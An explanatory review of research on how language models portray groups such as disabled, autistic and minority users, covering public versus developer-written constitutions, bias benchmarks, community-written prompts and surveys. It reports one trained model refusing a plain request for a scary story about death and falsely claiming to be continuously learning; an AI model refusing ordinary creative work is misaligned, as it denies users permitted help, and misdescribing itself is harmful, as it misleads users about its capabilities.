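Only Anthropic's list mentions stereotypes. One of its principles is to use fewer "stereotypes or other harmful generalizing statements about groups of people", and four others concern offence to people from non-Western or poorer societies. The closest principles from the public oppose racism, sexism and bigotry, and encourage acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds.

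The public list also includes a principle favoring the response that is most "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". This mainly concerns disabled people who use the model. A chatbot could follow it fully when talking to a blind user and still write stories in which every blind character needs rescuing. From the text alone, one would expect Anthropic's constitution to reduce stereotyping more than the public list does.

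### What changed after training

The researchers trained both models with the same pre-training data, human ratings of helpfulness, prompts, settings, number of training steps and random seeds. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size, mainly to check that their training had worked.

Early models answered the message "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate and harmful previous responses. Anthropic traced this to too much training data about harm and fixed it by giving that data less weight.

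The table shows the final models' scores. The Elo ratings come from people's choices between two models' answers, with Claude Instant's rating set at 0.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
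| "Harmfulness" (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public's principles did not make the model less capable. The last row is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmfulness" in their table, which would mean the public model did better, and "harmlessness" in the text, which would mean it did worse. In the text, they also conclude from this score that people found Anthropic's version slightly more *helpful*. They describe the difference as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had reported no significant difference. "Harmlessness" seems more likely to be the right label, since raters were choosing the answer they preferred. Either way, a gap of 22 points means that the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of the comparisons.

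Surprisingly, the public model's answers on a test based on American opinion polls were less like those of real Americans than the other model's were. The gap was two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, people who vote for an impartial chatbot may get one whose answers are less like their own.

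The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how often such differences arise. The public model explained that the moon landings were real, while the other model said it had no view. The public model refused to write a scary story about death, in line with the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". When asked whether it could learn new things, it said that it was continuously learning, which was untrue. The public list favours answers that show learning from mistakes, and the training seems to have taught the model to claim that it learns when it doesn't.

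### The bias result

The main evidence about fairness comes from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine social categories. For example, a model might read that a blind man and a sighted man applied for a job, then have to answer which of them was unqualified. One answer fits the stereotype, one goes against it and one is "unknown" (*Beyond Bias Scores*, 2025). "Unknown" is correct when the question doesn't include enough information to tell. Other versions add the missing facts to test whether the model uses them.

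For the questions with missing facts, the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. A score of zero means the model gives both kinds of answer equally often, and a positive score means it gives stereotyped answers more often.

The public model had a lower bias score than the model with Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories. The largest differences were for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small".

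Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain the result for disability, but something else probably contributed to the drop in bias. Bias also fell sharply for physical appearance, which no principle in the public constitution addresses. The developer's constitution explicitly discouraged stereotypes, yet the model trained on it showed more of them.

The public model may have been more willing to answer "unknown", which would lower its bias score. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 20 stereotyped answers, 10 that go against the stereotype and 70 "unknowns". Its bias score is 0.10. Another model gives 10 stereotyped answers, 5 that go against the stereotype and 85 "unknowns", and scores 0.05. Yet when they choose a person, both models pick the stereotyped answer two times out of three. Several principles in the public constitution would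 encourage this caution, including one against giving information without high confidence in it. The model's reluctance to answer political questions is also consistent with this explanation. Comparing how often each model answered "unknown" would help show whether it is correct.

This kind of caution is useful when an employer asks a chatbot which applicant is unqualified, but it helps little with portrayal. A model writing a story about a blind man at work can't answer "unknown", because it has to give him a job, a personality and something to do.

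Other research confirms that BBQ is a poor substitute for testing what models write. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared models' BBQ scores with the bias in text they generated from similar ambiguous situations. The two were unrelated in English and had a slightly negative relationship in Korean. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that BBQ can be unstable even as a multiple-choice test, because changing the order of the answers could alter conclusions about a model's bias.

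### Authorship, chance and the grader

Huang and colleagues kept everything but the constitution the same, so they isolated the effect of its text fairly well, apart from chance. They did not isolate the effect of who wrote it, because the two lists also differ in length, repetition, subject matter and tone, and Anthropic's staff could have written the same list as the public. To test authorship, researchers could ask the public and the developer to write the same number of principles on the same topics, in the same format.

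Anthropic also says that using shared training prompts was "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A principle about disabled people can't have much effect if hardly any prompts involve disability. The experiment may therefore have underestimated the effect the public's principles could have.

The text of a constitution also leaves a lot to the grader. The public list asks for answers that "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter", and also for answers that least encourage bigotry. If a user requests a joke about blind people, these principles may favour different answers, and the researchers left such conflicts to the model. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles, letting a language model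 judge from the whole list and taking a majority vote of the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of choices, so even a group that writes good principles depends on how somebody else's software combines them.

Chance is harder to rule out, because Huang and colleagues report results for only one model per constitution. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and repeating it can produce a noticeably different model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same training five times with different random seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Huang and colleagues gave both models the same seed, but a different seed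 might still have changed the gap between them.

The public model's lead in all nine categories is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the scores all come from the same two models. One unusually cautious training run could lower all nine scores together. The public model could therefore lead in every category by chance more often than once in 512 attempts, the rate expected if the categories were independent.

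The comparison with Claude Instant is another reason for doubt. The public model was less biased than Claude Instant in only six of the nine categories. In the other three, Claude Instant beat the model trained on Anthropic's constitution by at least as much as the public model did, even though Anthropic used that same constitution to train its Claude models. Other differences in training can therefore matter as much as replacing the developer's principles with the public's, at least for some categories.

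Researchers could deal with the problem by training perhaps five models on each constitution and comparing the averages. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, found that bias scores varied moderately across three training runs, but their averages showed reliable trends.

### Positive and negative wording

Some of the difference between the models may come from the public's preference for saying what an AI should do. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 185 principles by having a small language model, Llama 3 8B, use each one to choose between pairs of answers in 1,800 conversations. The principles included those in Anthropic's constitution and the 40 statements that Huang and colleagues' participants had most agreed or disagreed with. The researchers then checked whether people had preferred the same answers.

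The model's choices matched people's 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Positive wording, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", raised the odds of a match by 27%. That would increase a match rate of 55% to about 61%. Principles about actions led to slightly more matches than principles about character traits.

The pattern seemed to reverse after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's constitution and had another copy of Llama 3 compare its answers with those of the original model, using one principle at a time. The trained model won 63% of the comparisons on avoiding aggression, but 34% on respecting human rights and 26% on being friendly. The researchers conclude that models learn negative, specific rules more easily than positive, abstract ones.

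If so, the public writes principles in the form that is harder for models to learn. Developers could reword them, but Huang and colleagues changed the statements as little as possible to avoid attributing to participants things they hadn't said. Turning "be accessible to people with disabilities" into a list of things to avoid might produce a better model, but it might also make the constitution less faithful to what the participants wrote.

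But the evidence for this is mixed. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train models on positive and negative versions of the same principle, so the effect of wording is hard to separate from that of subject matter. Most of the successful principles were about caution and cultural sensitivity, while most of the unsuccessful ones were about ethics and rights. The worst result, 23%, was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained model won 45.5% of its comparisons, so according to this judge, it followed its constitution slightly less well than the original model did.

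A second model, trained on just 15 of the 58 principles, performed about as well as the model trained on all of them. It was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards (0.68 against 0.58) and almost as good at refusing misuse (0.69 against 0.70). The researchers chose the 15 with a statistical method that removes redundant principles and keeps those with strong links to others. Using fewer principles would save developers effort, but this method could easily remove a rule that matters to one small group and seldom affects a conversation.

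### Later tests

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between a public constitution and a developer's. Work on some later constitutions addresses a different question. For example, *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss charter that the model's developers wrote before asking 163 residents whether they agreed with it.

The closest later experiment is in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), which trained two copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, each on a different constitution of ten principles. A language model had inferred one constitution from people's choices between pairs of answers. The other drew on the reasons people gave for such choices and on their statements about how AI should behave. The experiment therefore compares two ways of learning from people, since no developer wrote either constitution.

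The models' BBQ bias scores were almost identical, at 0.063 for the model trained on the constitution based on reasons and values and 0.061 for the other. Their written answers to 100 provocative prompts differed more. The researchers found discriminatory content in none of the first model's answers and in 6% of the second's. The first model also argued against discrimination more often, in 29% of answers compared with 19%. If Bell and colleagues had used only BBQ, they would have concluded that the choice of constitution made no difference to bias.

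On BBQ questions that didn't provide enough facts to settle the answer, both models gave the correct answer, "unknown", only about 8% of the time, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. Their bias scores were still low because their wrong answers were split fairly evenly between the stereotype and its opposite. A model can therefore get a low bias score either by declining to guess or by guessing about equally in both directions.

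The written answers are better evidence about portrayal, but they have limits. The researchers classified the answers themselves, the prompts were designed to provoke harmful replies, and each constitution again had only one trained model. Six discriminatory answers out of 100 is also a small number to base a comparison on.

Bell and colleagues also found a problem with voting on principles one at a time. When 51 people compared the complete constitutions, 40 preferred the one based on reasons and values for governing AI in the United States, and 10 preferred the other. When 50 different people rated individual principles, they showed no significant preference for those from either constitution, although they rated the principles from the less popular one as somewhat fairer. People may care about what a constitution covers as a whole, which Polis votes don't measure. For example, voters could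 approve 75 sensible principles without noticing that none of them mentions stereotypes.

Anthropic says in a policy memo that the collective method can produce models better tailored to specific communities. The experiment did not test this, but it would be easy to adapt the method by inviting only members of the affected group to vote. For example, 1,000 blind voters would give informed answers to statements about guide canes instead of skipping them. But small minorities could still be outvoted under the same scoring rule. If deafblind people made up 5% of each cluster and all rejected a statement about canes that everyone else supported, the statement would again score about 0.90 and be accepted.

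## Tests of community guidance given to a model at the time of use

Researchers can test a written instruction by adding it to the prompt, without training the model. They can send the same request with and without the instruction and compare the answers. Answers vary at random, so they should repeat each request, but even twenty repeats take minutes and cost very little. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had to train a separate model on each constitution.

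Retrieval takes a little more preparation because software must first cut the stored text into short passages and turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then turns the user's request into a list of numbers too, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt.

A poor result is hard to interpret because the instruction may be bad, the model may not have followed it, or the model may have too little information about the group to follow it. A consumer product may also add its developer's hidden instructions, so results are easier to interpret when researchers access the model directly.

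### Explanations from minorities in Bangladesh

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) used retrieval to give GPT-4 explanations from two affected groups in Bangladesh: Hindus and the Chakma, an Indigenous people who live mainly in the south-eastern hills. Eleven members of each group spent a month in private Facebook and WhatsApp discussions. They shared posts that they found insensitive but that the majority tended to dismiss, and explained what was wrong with them. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma. In one post, someone mocked people for guarding Hindu temples and offered to help if the idols needed breaking. A participant responded by explaining why many Hindus worship through images and comparing idols with the symbols of other religions.

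The researchers asked GPT-4 whether posts could be hateful, hurtful or insensitive, with and without access to these explanations. They also told it to answer in one of five roles: teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector. They evaluated the answers in three ways.

| What they measured | Who judged | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the text | Software | GPT-4 with and without the explanations | A difference (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵⁴) |
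| Factual accuracy | Two experts, one from each minority, on ten posts | GPT-4 with and without the explanations | Comments mostly favouring the explanations; no scores |
| Usefulness | 15 people from majority and minority groups | The five roles | Preferences varied by ethnicity (p = 0.0104), with no clear difference by religion (p = 0.596) |

The tiny p-value in the first row means that the explanations changed the answers, not that they improved them. Adding almost any two paragraphs to a prompt would probably have done the same. Das and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes. The test of usefulness compared only the roles, so it can't show whether anyone found the explanations helpful.

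The two experts' comments are the best evidence in the study. In one post, the writer told people who wanted the army to leave the hills that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in this without the explanations, but called the post dismissive when it had them. The expert on Indigenous rights considered the second answer more accurate. The Hindu expert thought GPT-4's answers without the explanations were mostly right but shallow. Neither version of GPT-4 commented on a sexual obscenity aimed at Indigenous women in another post, although the word was in the text both were given.

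The test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers took the test posts from the same collection that the system searched, so it could find the explanation participants had written for each one. That is closer to looking up an answer than to applying a community's reasoning to a new post. Participants had objected to every post in the collection, so the test can't show whether the explanations would also make GPT-4 object to harmless posts.

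Mod-Guide gives feedback on what other people have written and doesn't test how GPT-4 itself portrays Hindus or the Chakma. Retrieval may work less well when GPT-4 is doing the writing. An offensive post contains words that help the software find the right explanation, but a request for a story about a Chakma student contains little more than the group's name. The system might therefore retrieve something irrelevant, such as an explanation about the army for a story set in a kitchen.

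Das and colleagues chose retrieval over fine-tuning partly because people can trace an answer back to the explanation behind it and communities can add to the collection later.

### Prompts from residents of Montréal

In *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025), residents wrote 443 prompts describing city scenes and what they valued in them. Organisations for disabled people, immigrants, older people, women, LGBTQ+ people and neighbourhoods helped to recruit the residents. Mushkani expanded the set to 3,317 prompts by paraphrasing the originals and adding scenarios, so residents wrote at most 13% of the final set.

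A language model then had to choose between a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a compromise answer to disputed questions about transport, streets and public space. It chose the compromise 24% of the time with one opinionated prompt by a single author, and 48 to 52% of the time with prompts from the shared collection. Reviewers from six groups, including disabled people and ethnic minorities, rated the results from the single author's prompt 4.35 out of 7 on average. The average was 4.92 when maintainers had selected the shared prompts using quotas for each group, and 5.48 when minority organisations could also veto prompts that led to harmful answers.

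Mushkani's conclusion that individual prompting can make a model less neutral is based on only one individual prompt, which was deliberately strong. A cautious author might have produced as many compromises as the shared collection did, so a fair comparison would need prompts from many individual authors. The rise in satisfaction with the veto is also hard to explain, since the veto applied to the same selected prompts, though the reviewers may have liked having it.

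The results are limited evidence about portrayal, because nobody judged how the model described a group. A compromise may be sensible in city planning, but in portrayal it can produce something nobody chose, such as the folded cane. The collection also had gaps, with LGBTQ+ and Indigenous terms each appearing in only about 1% of prompts, even though LGBTQ+ organisations had helped with recruitment.

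The veto could be more useful for portrayal than the prompts were, because it would protect small groups that a majority can outvote. For instance, an organisation of deafblind people could flag a harmful answer, which would suspend the prompt behind it until maintainers had reviewed it, with a right of appeal. In an invented log of 50 incidents for each system, the average time to deal with a harmful answer was 30.5 hours with open contributions and 5.6 hours with the veto. Because the log was invented, these figures reflect how Mushkani expects the veto to work.

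Mushkani also proposes "prompt strikes", in which authors withdraw their prompts to protest misuse. Authors can do this only while their guidance stays outside the model.

### The same group in different words

A small change in wording can alter a portrayal even when the facts stay the same. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, 2025) studied *persona prompts*, which tell a model to answer as a member of a group. They tested five openly available models on 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. They assigned each role in three ways (directly, in the third person or through a short interview) and identified each group in three ways (by a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", labelled categories or a surname and title).

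The effect was clearest in the language of the answers. All the prompts were in English, but some models replied in another language when the persona was Hispanic. The table shows how often this happened when OLMo-2 32B, one of the five models, described itself as a Hispanic person.

| Type of prompt | Self-descriptions not in English |
|---|---|
| "You are a Hispanic woman" | 72.2% |
| "Think of a Hispanic woman" | 98.8% |
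| An interview in which she states her gender and ethnicity | 0% |
| A surname and title, such as "Ms. Garcia" | 0% |

The percentages also include Hispanic men and nonbinary people. The interview names the group as openly as the direct prompt does, so the improvement can't come only from hiding the person's ethnicity.

The researchers also counted *marked words*, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (white people for race, men for gender). Typical marked words included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "hospitality" and "faith" for Middle Eastern men, and "beer" and "computer" for white men. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most marked words and the least varied descriptions. Names and interviews reduced the number of marked words in all five models and narrowed the gaps between groups.

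But fewer marked words don't necessarily mean a better portrayal. Using a surname may reduce marked words partly because the model doesn't associate it with the group at all. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Some groups may also want the words that Lutz and colleagues count against a model. "Heritage" was a marked word for several groups, and the Short Stature Society of Kenya wanted its library to show the cultures of 42 tribes. The researchers wrote all the prompts and chose the measures, and no members of the groups judged the descriptions.

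Anyone comparing guidance from a group with guidance from experts should put both in the same format. If blind people wrote "You are a blind man" and specialists wrote an interview, the specialists' guidance might work better because of its format. A developer who knows how the model responds to different formats could also rewrite the group's instruction, as long as the group then checked the model's answers.

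### Revising an instruction after seeing the answers

People who write instructions for a model seldom get them right the first time. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shows users three possible replies from a chatbot and lets them praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. A language model turns this feedback into a principle, which the tool adds to the chatbot's prompt, and the user can then try again.

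Fourteen professionals at a technology company each worked on two chatbots, one for holidays and one for meals. They used the tool to improve one chatbot. For the other, they saw one reply at a time and wrote the principles without help. They produced an average of 6.8 principles with the tool and 4.4 without it. They also felt that the principles they wrote with the tool guided the chatbot better (5.8 against 4.0 out of 7), but nobody else rated the chatbots' replies.

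The participants' mistakes are more instructive than their ratings. One participant wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning a meal, but wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences". Vague principles like this often had no effect. Another approved a principle about asking for the user's budget, and the chatbot then asked only about money. A third asked for at least ten recommendations and later for exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between the two.

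The tool also makes it harder to say who wrote the guidance. A language model phrased 81 of the 95 principles, and for 45 of those it had also suggested the reason the participant picked. If an affected group used such a tool, members would need to check that the suggestions hadn't replaced their own views.

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) lets communities write and revise instructions together. Members of a chat server propose when a bot should respond and what it should do. A language model looks for wording that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects, then writes test messages that could expose the problem. Members see the bot's replies and vote on them. When somebody edits the instruction, the system runs the saved messages again, so that fixing one reply doesn't spoil another unnoticed. By default, an instruction needs three votes before the bot starts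 using it.

In a separate survey of 90 people, most said that these difficult messages revealed more problems than ordinary test messages did. Six communities then used the system for five days. Their 31 participants made 137 proposals and saved 800 test messages, nearly all generated by the system. Participants said that 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. One group lost enthusiasm for a joke "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings. The communities were mostly small groups of people who already knew one another, and no outsiders judged the bots. But a community could use the same process to write rules about how a model portrays its members.

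*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by several of the same researchers, used cases that did not include a model's answers. In the study, 68 students in two university courses wrote rules about using AI in their coursework. About half of them also voted on cases, such as a student using AI to brainstorm a project, and the system flagged rules that conflicted with the votes. The table shows how many rules won clear majority support.

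| Course | With cases | Without cases |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Second | 8 of 11 (73%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |

In the second course, both groups wrote about the same number of popular rules, and the main effect of the cases was to reduce the number of unpopular ones. Students from outside the courses saw no significant difference in quality between the two groups' rules. Some preferred the more specific rules, while others thought they had too much detail to remember. Cases can therefore help people agree on a rule without making outsiders think it is better.

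### Illustration: making "independent" testable

The following example is invented, and nobody has run this test. Suppose a group of blind people gives a language model the instruction "Show blind people as independent" and asks for stories about a blind woman who runs a shop. The group might revise the instruction like this:

| Instruction | What the stories reveal |
|---|---|
| "Show blind people as independent." | Readers disagree about which stories pass. Some think owning a shop is enough, while others expect her to work alone. |
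| "Nobody should help a blind character." | The rule would forbid the scene chosen by the Kenyan organisation, in which a sighted assistant helps the owner arrange her shelves. |
| "If a blind adult in a story gets help, she decides what help she wants." | Readers can answer yes or no for each story. |

The group should also try requests where the guidance might cause problems. A story about a man who lost his sight yesterday may be more truthful if he doesn't know what help he needs. A summary of a real accident must report what happened, regardless of who made the decisions. The word "story" in the final version may not exclude news stories, so the group might change it to "fiction" and rerun all the earlier requests.

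The group could measure the instruction's effect by generating 20 shop stories with it and 20 without it. Every prompt would ask for an assistant in the story so that the rule always applies. Readers who hadn't helped write the rule would judge whether each story followed it, without knowing which stories were generated with the instruction. If 17 stories passed with the instruction and 8 without it, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. The readers should also rate how much they liked each story overall, because a story in which the shop owner makes every decision herself can still portray her as an inspirational cliché.

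### No direct comparison with experts' instructions

No published study seems to have given the same model instructions from an affected group and from experts, then compared the resulting portrayals. The nearest studies mix the two sources or test something else. Xu and colleagues, for instance, gave judge models guidelines from both specialists and advocacy organisations. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the guidelines for describing disabled people in pictures combine external standards with professional practice, advocacy and lived experience, so nobody can tell what each contributed.

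Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) compared disabled people's judgements with a model's in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. GPT-4o wrote short stories about people with seven kinds of disability, and the researchers kept only those that at least two-thirds of pilot readers from the relevant group found ableist. In one, a blind character called Emily felt "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee filled the room. The researchers then recruited 110 disabled people, all with degrees and some training in disability or diversity, to mark ableist phrases, explain the problem and suggest better wording. GPT-4o did the same task.

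More than 100 other disabled people compared the results. They agreed equally with both versions but significantly preferred GPT-4o's because it was more consistent and easier to read. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human version. The comparison favoured GPT-4o in one respect, because one model produced its entire version while the human version drew on many people's comments. The researchers also asked the human annotators to sound like a spell checker and leave out personal experiences, which may have removed some of what disabled people could add.

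The experiment compared comments on stories but didn't use either set as instructions for writing new stories. GPT-4o had written the ableist stories itself, so it could identify faults that it hadn't avoided. For such faults, telling a model to check its draft for ableism might work as well as detailed instructions from disabled people or experts. A direct comparison should therefore include this simple reminder and a version with no instruction.

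## Surveys and interviews on what people ask for

In a recent experiment, Americans chose among eleven AI-generated pictures to decide how many of ten firefighters should be women. On average, they chose about the same share of women as they thought there was in real life. In another study, autistic adults read advice that language models had adapted for autistic users and talked with researchers for an hour or more. Some objected to being treated as an average. The Americans were mostly judging pictures of other people, while the autistic adults were judging advice meant for people like themselves.

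### Three standards for proportions

Suppose a user asks for a picture of ten chief executives. *Proportional* representation would match the current share of women in the job. Women run about 10% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, so the picture would include one woman. *Equal* representation would include five women. *Corrective* representation would show more women than men, perhaps all ten, to make up for past exclusion or to change what viewers expect.

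Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, found that researchers who check image generators for bias use different standards and rarely justify their choice. That choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, a generator that drew three women among ten chief executives would show too many women if images should match the real proportion, but too few if they should show equal numbers of women and men.

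### What 719 Americans chose

Richter and colleagues recruited 719 people online who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first answered 15 questions about American statistics, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Six concerned the study's categories: chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists. (The study's word was "kindergartner", but participants thought only 21% were men, so most of them probably didn't think of children.) The other nine, on subjects such as depression, served to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures, each showing ten people from the same category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and said which mix was appropriate.

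In every category, the average choice was well away from an equal split and leaned towards the gender participants believed was the majority. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, it did not differ significantly from participants' estimate of the real proportion. Answers were similar between women and men, and between people with more and less sexist attitudes.

The individual answers vary more than the averages suggest. The table shows how participants' choices compared with their own estimates.

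| Category | Same as their estimate | More balanced, same majority | Equal | Majority reversed | More one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 18% | 43% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 32% | 14% | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Nurse | 26% | 29% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 30% | 21% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 24% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| Thief | 26% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

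The rows don't add up to 100% because they omit people who thought the category was evenly split or named the wrong majority.

Only 26% of all participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated. Richter and colleagues argue that the true figure is higher, because people who had just answered 15 questions may have forgotten what they said. That is reasonable, and counting everyone whose choice was within one person in ten of their estimate raises the figure to about 60%.

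However, forgetting should push answers in both directions. For chief executives, 64% of participants wanted more women than they thought there were, and only 12% wanted fewer. The researchers classed an answer as corrective only if it reversed the majority, so someone who believed two in ten chief executives were women and asked for four fit none of the three standards.

For firefighters, 37% of participants wanted the picture more male than their estimate and 28% wanted it less male. These answers largely cancelled out, which helps explain why the average looked proportional. About 14% of all participants wanted only the majority gender, apparently because they were thinking of a typical example rather than a cross-section.

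The experiment is good evidence that few people want a fixed 50:50 split. The evidence that they want pictures to match reality is weaker, and it is weakest for pictures of chief executives.

### Preferences, statistics and fairness

Participants based their choices on beliefs that may be wrong. They estimated that 20% of chief executives were women, twice the share in the Fortune 500. A developer would therefore have to choose between public belief and official figures.

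Official figures also depend on how broadly an occupation is defined. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of gender stereotypes in image generators, used US labour statistics in which 48% of scientists are women. But women make up about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. If a generator placed every "scientist" in a physics laboratory and showed half of them as women, it would roughly match the figure for scientists but not the figure for physicists.

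Richter and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect statistics would not settle what is fair. People may get their ideas about who does a job partly from pictures, so a generator that copies those ideas could help preserve them. Accurate pictures can also confirm a group's lower standing, as Engelmann and Susser argue about doctors and nurses.

The experiment also doesn't show what underrepresented groups would choose. About 60 women took part per category, and their answers are evidence against assuming that women want equal numbers. But probably few of them were firefighters or chief executives. A woman who works as a firefighter may care more about whether the public expects to see women in her job.

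The proportional standard leaves small groups out of most pictures. If one shopkeeper in 200 were blind, a proportional generator would include a blind person in about one of every 20 pictures of ten shopkeepers. The lead of the Kenyan blind trust wanted pictures of blind people doing new or rare jobs because others did not expect them to do those jobs. His choices were closer to corrective representation than to what most of the Americans chose.

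Answering 15 questions about statistics could also have encouraged participants to treat the pictures as a statistical matter. The pictures they judged showed crowds, while many users ask for a picture of one person, which can't reflect a population's proportions by itself. A developer could apply the proportions across thousands of requests, but no user would see the overall mix.

### Reasons behind a preference

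Interviews suggest that some people who choose a stereotypical picture want something recognisable. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to describe or sketch what they expected from prompts such as "a photo of a French person". The researchers then showed participants generated pictures, without saying at first that AI had made them. Participants also compared pictures from the original prompts with pictures from versions that a language model had rewritten to avoid stereotypes.

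Rewriting the prompts reduced the pictures' scores on the researchers' stereotype index by 51 to 69%, depending on the type of prompt. Participants said they valued inclusivity but often found the stereotypical pictures closer to what they had expected. The rewritten prompts tended to produce more generic pictures, so participants may have wanted the lost detail rather than the stereotype. A better test would replace the stereotypical details with equally specific ones, for example by showing a French person repairing a particular make of tram.

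People can also reject diversity in one form and welcome it in another. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), participants used several interfaces for generating images. One simply made the people more diverse and produced Second World War soldiers of various races and genders, which a participant called historically inaccurate and likely to mislead. Another also included under-represented groups but added text that helped users interpret the pictures, and participants described its results as more authentic and "grounded in reality". If the researchers had asked only how diverse the soldiers should be, they might have concluded that these participants opposed diversity.

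### Advice for users who say they are autistic

When a model advises autistic users to stay at home, its advice reflects an assumption about what autistic people are like, even if the model never describes them. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured how mentioning autism changed models' advice, then asked autistic people what they thought of the changes.

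The researchers started with 12 documented stereotypes and wrote a dilemma for each. For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks. Six language models expanded each dilemma into 120 versions, then chose between the two options with and without a statement such as "I am autistic". To check that each dilemma was sensitive to the stereotype it was meant to test, the researchers did separate runs in which the user claimed the stereotypical trait or its opposite, for example poor or good social skills. The experiment produced about 345,000 answers.

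Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The clearest changes concerned the stereotypes that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous and uninterested in romance. Models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, stick with familiar things, avoid confrontation and stay home instead of going on a date. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% when the user didn't. Mentioning autism had little effect on advice related to the stereotypes about low intelligence, meanness and honesty.

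Stereotypes explain only part of this. A trait and autism often changed the advice most in different dilemmas, and the average correlation between the two effects was at most 0.33 for any model. Wohn and colleagues suspect that models also become more cautious in general, or give advice based on assumptions about what autistic people want to hear. All six models were old by late 2026, and the forced choice between two options was artificial, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

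The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. Only one participant said they would not mention autism when asking a model for personal advice. The others generally wanted mentioning it to change the advice, but not always in the way the models had changed it.

Changes in style had the most support. Several participants liked specific steps and direct language, and some criticised the ordinary answers as wordy and vague. But they didn't want the cold, clinical tone that sometimes came with the change, which prompted the remark about Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*. One also objected that models praised other users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in.

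Participants disagreed about whether autism should change the decision itself. One appreciated cautious advice because she didn't want a model to push her into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while a third thought the same advice made some sense. Some recognised themselves in the stereotypes, but one said the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

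That complaint is a good reason not to extend the proportional standard from crowds to individuals. If 70% of autistic people preferred to skip office drinks, a model that told every autistic user to skip them would be wrong for the other 30%. Several participants preferred to describe particular traits or needs instead of just saying they were autistic. Others wanted a menu for entering such details, or a way to compare answers with and without mentioning autism. These requests are closer to a specification than a verdict on a single answer is, because a developer can learn from them what information the model should use.

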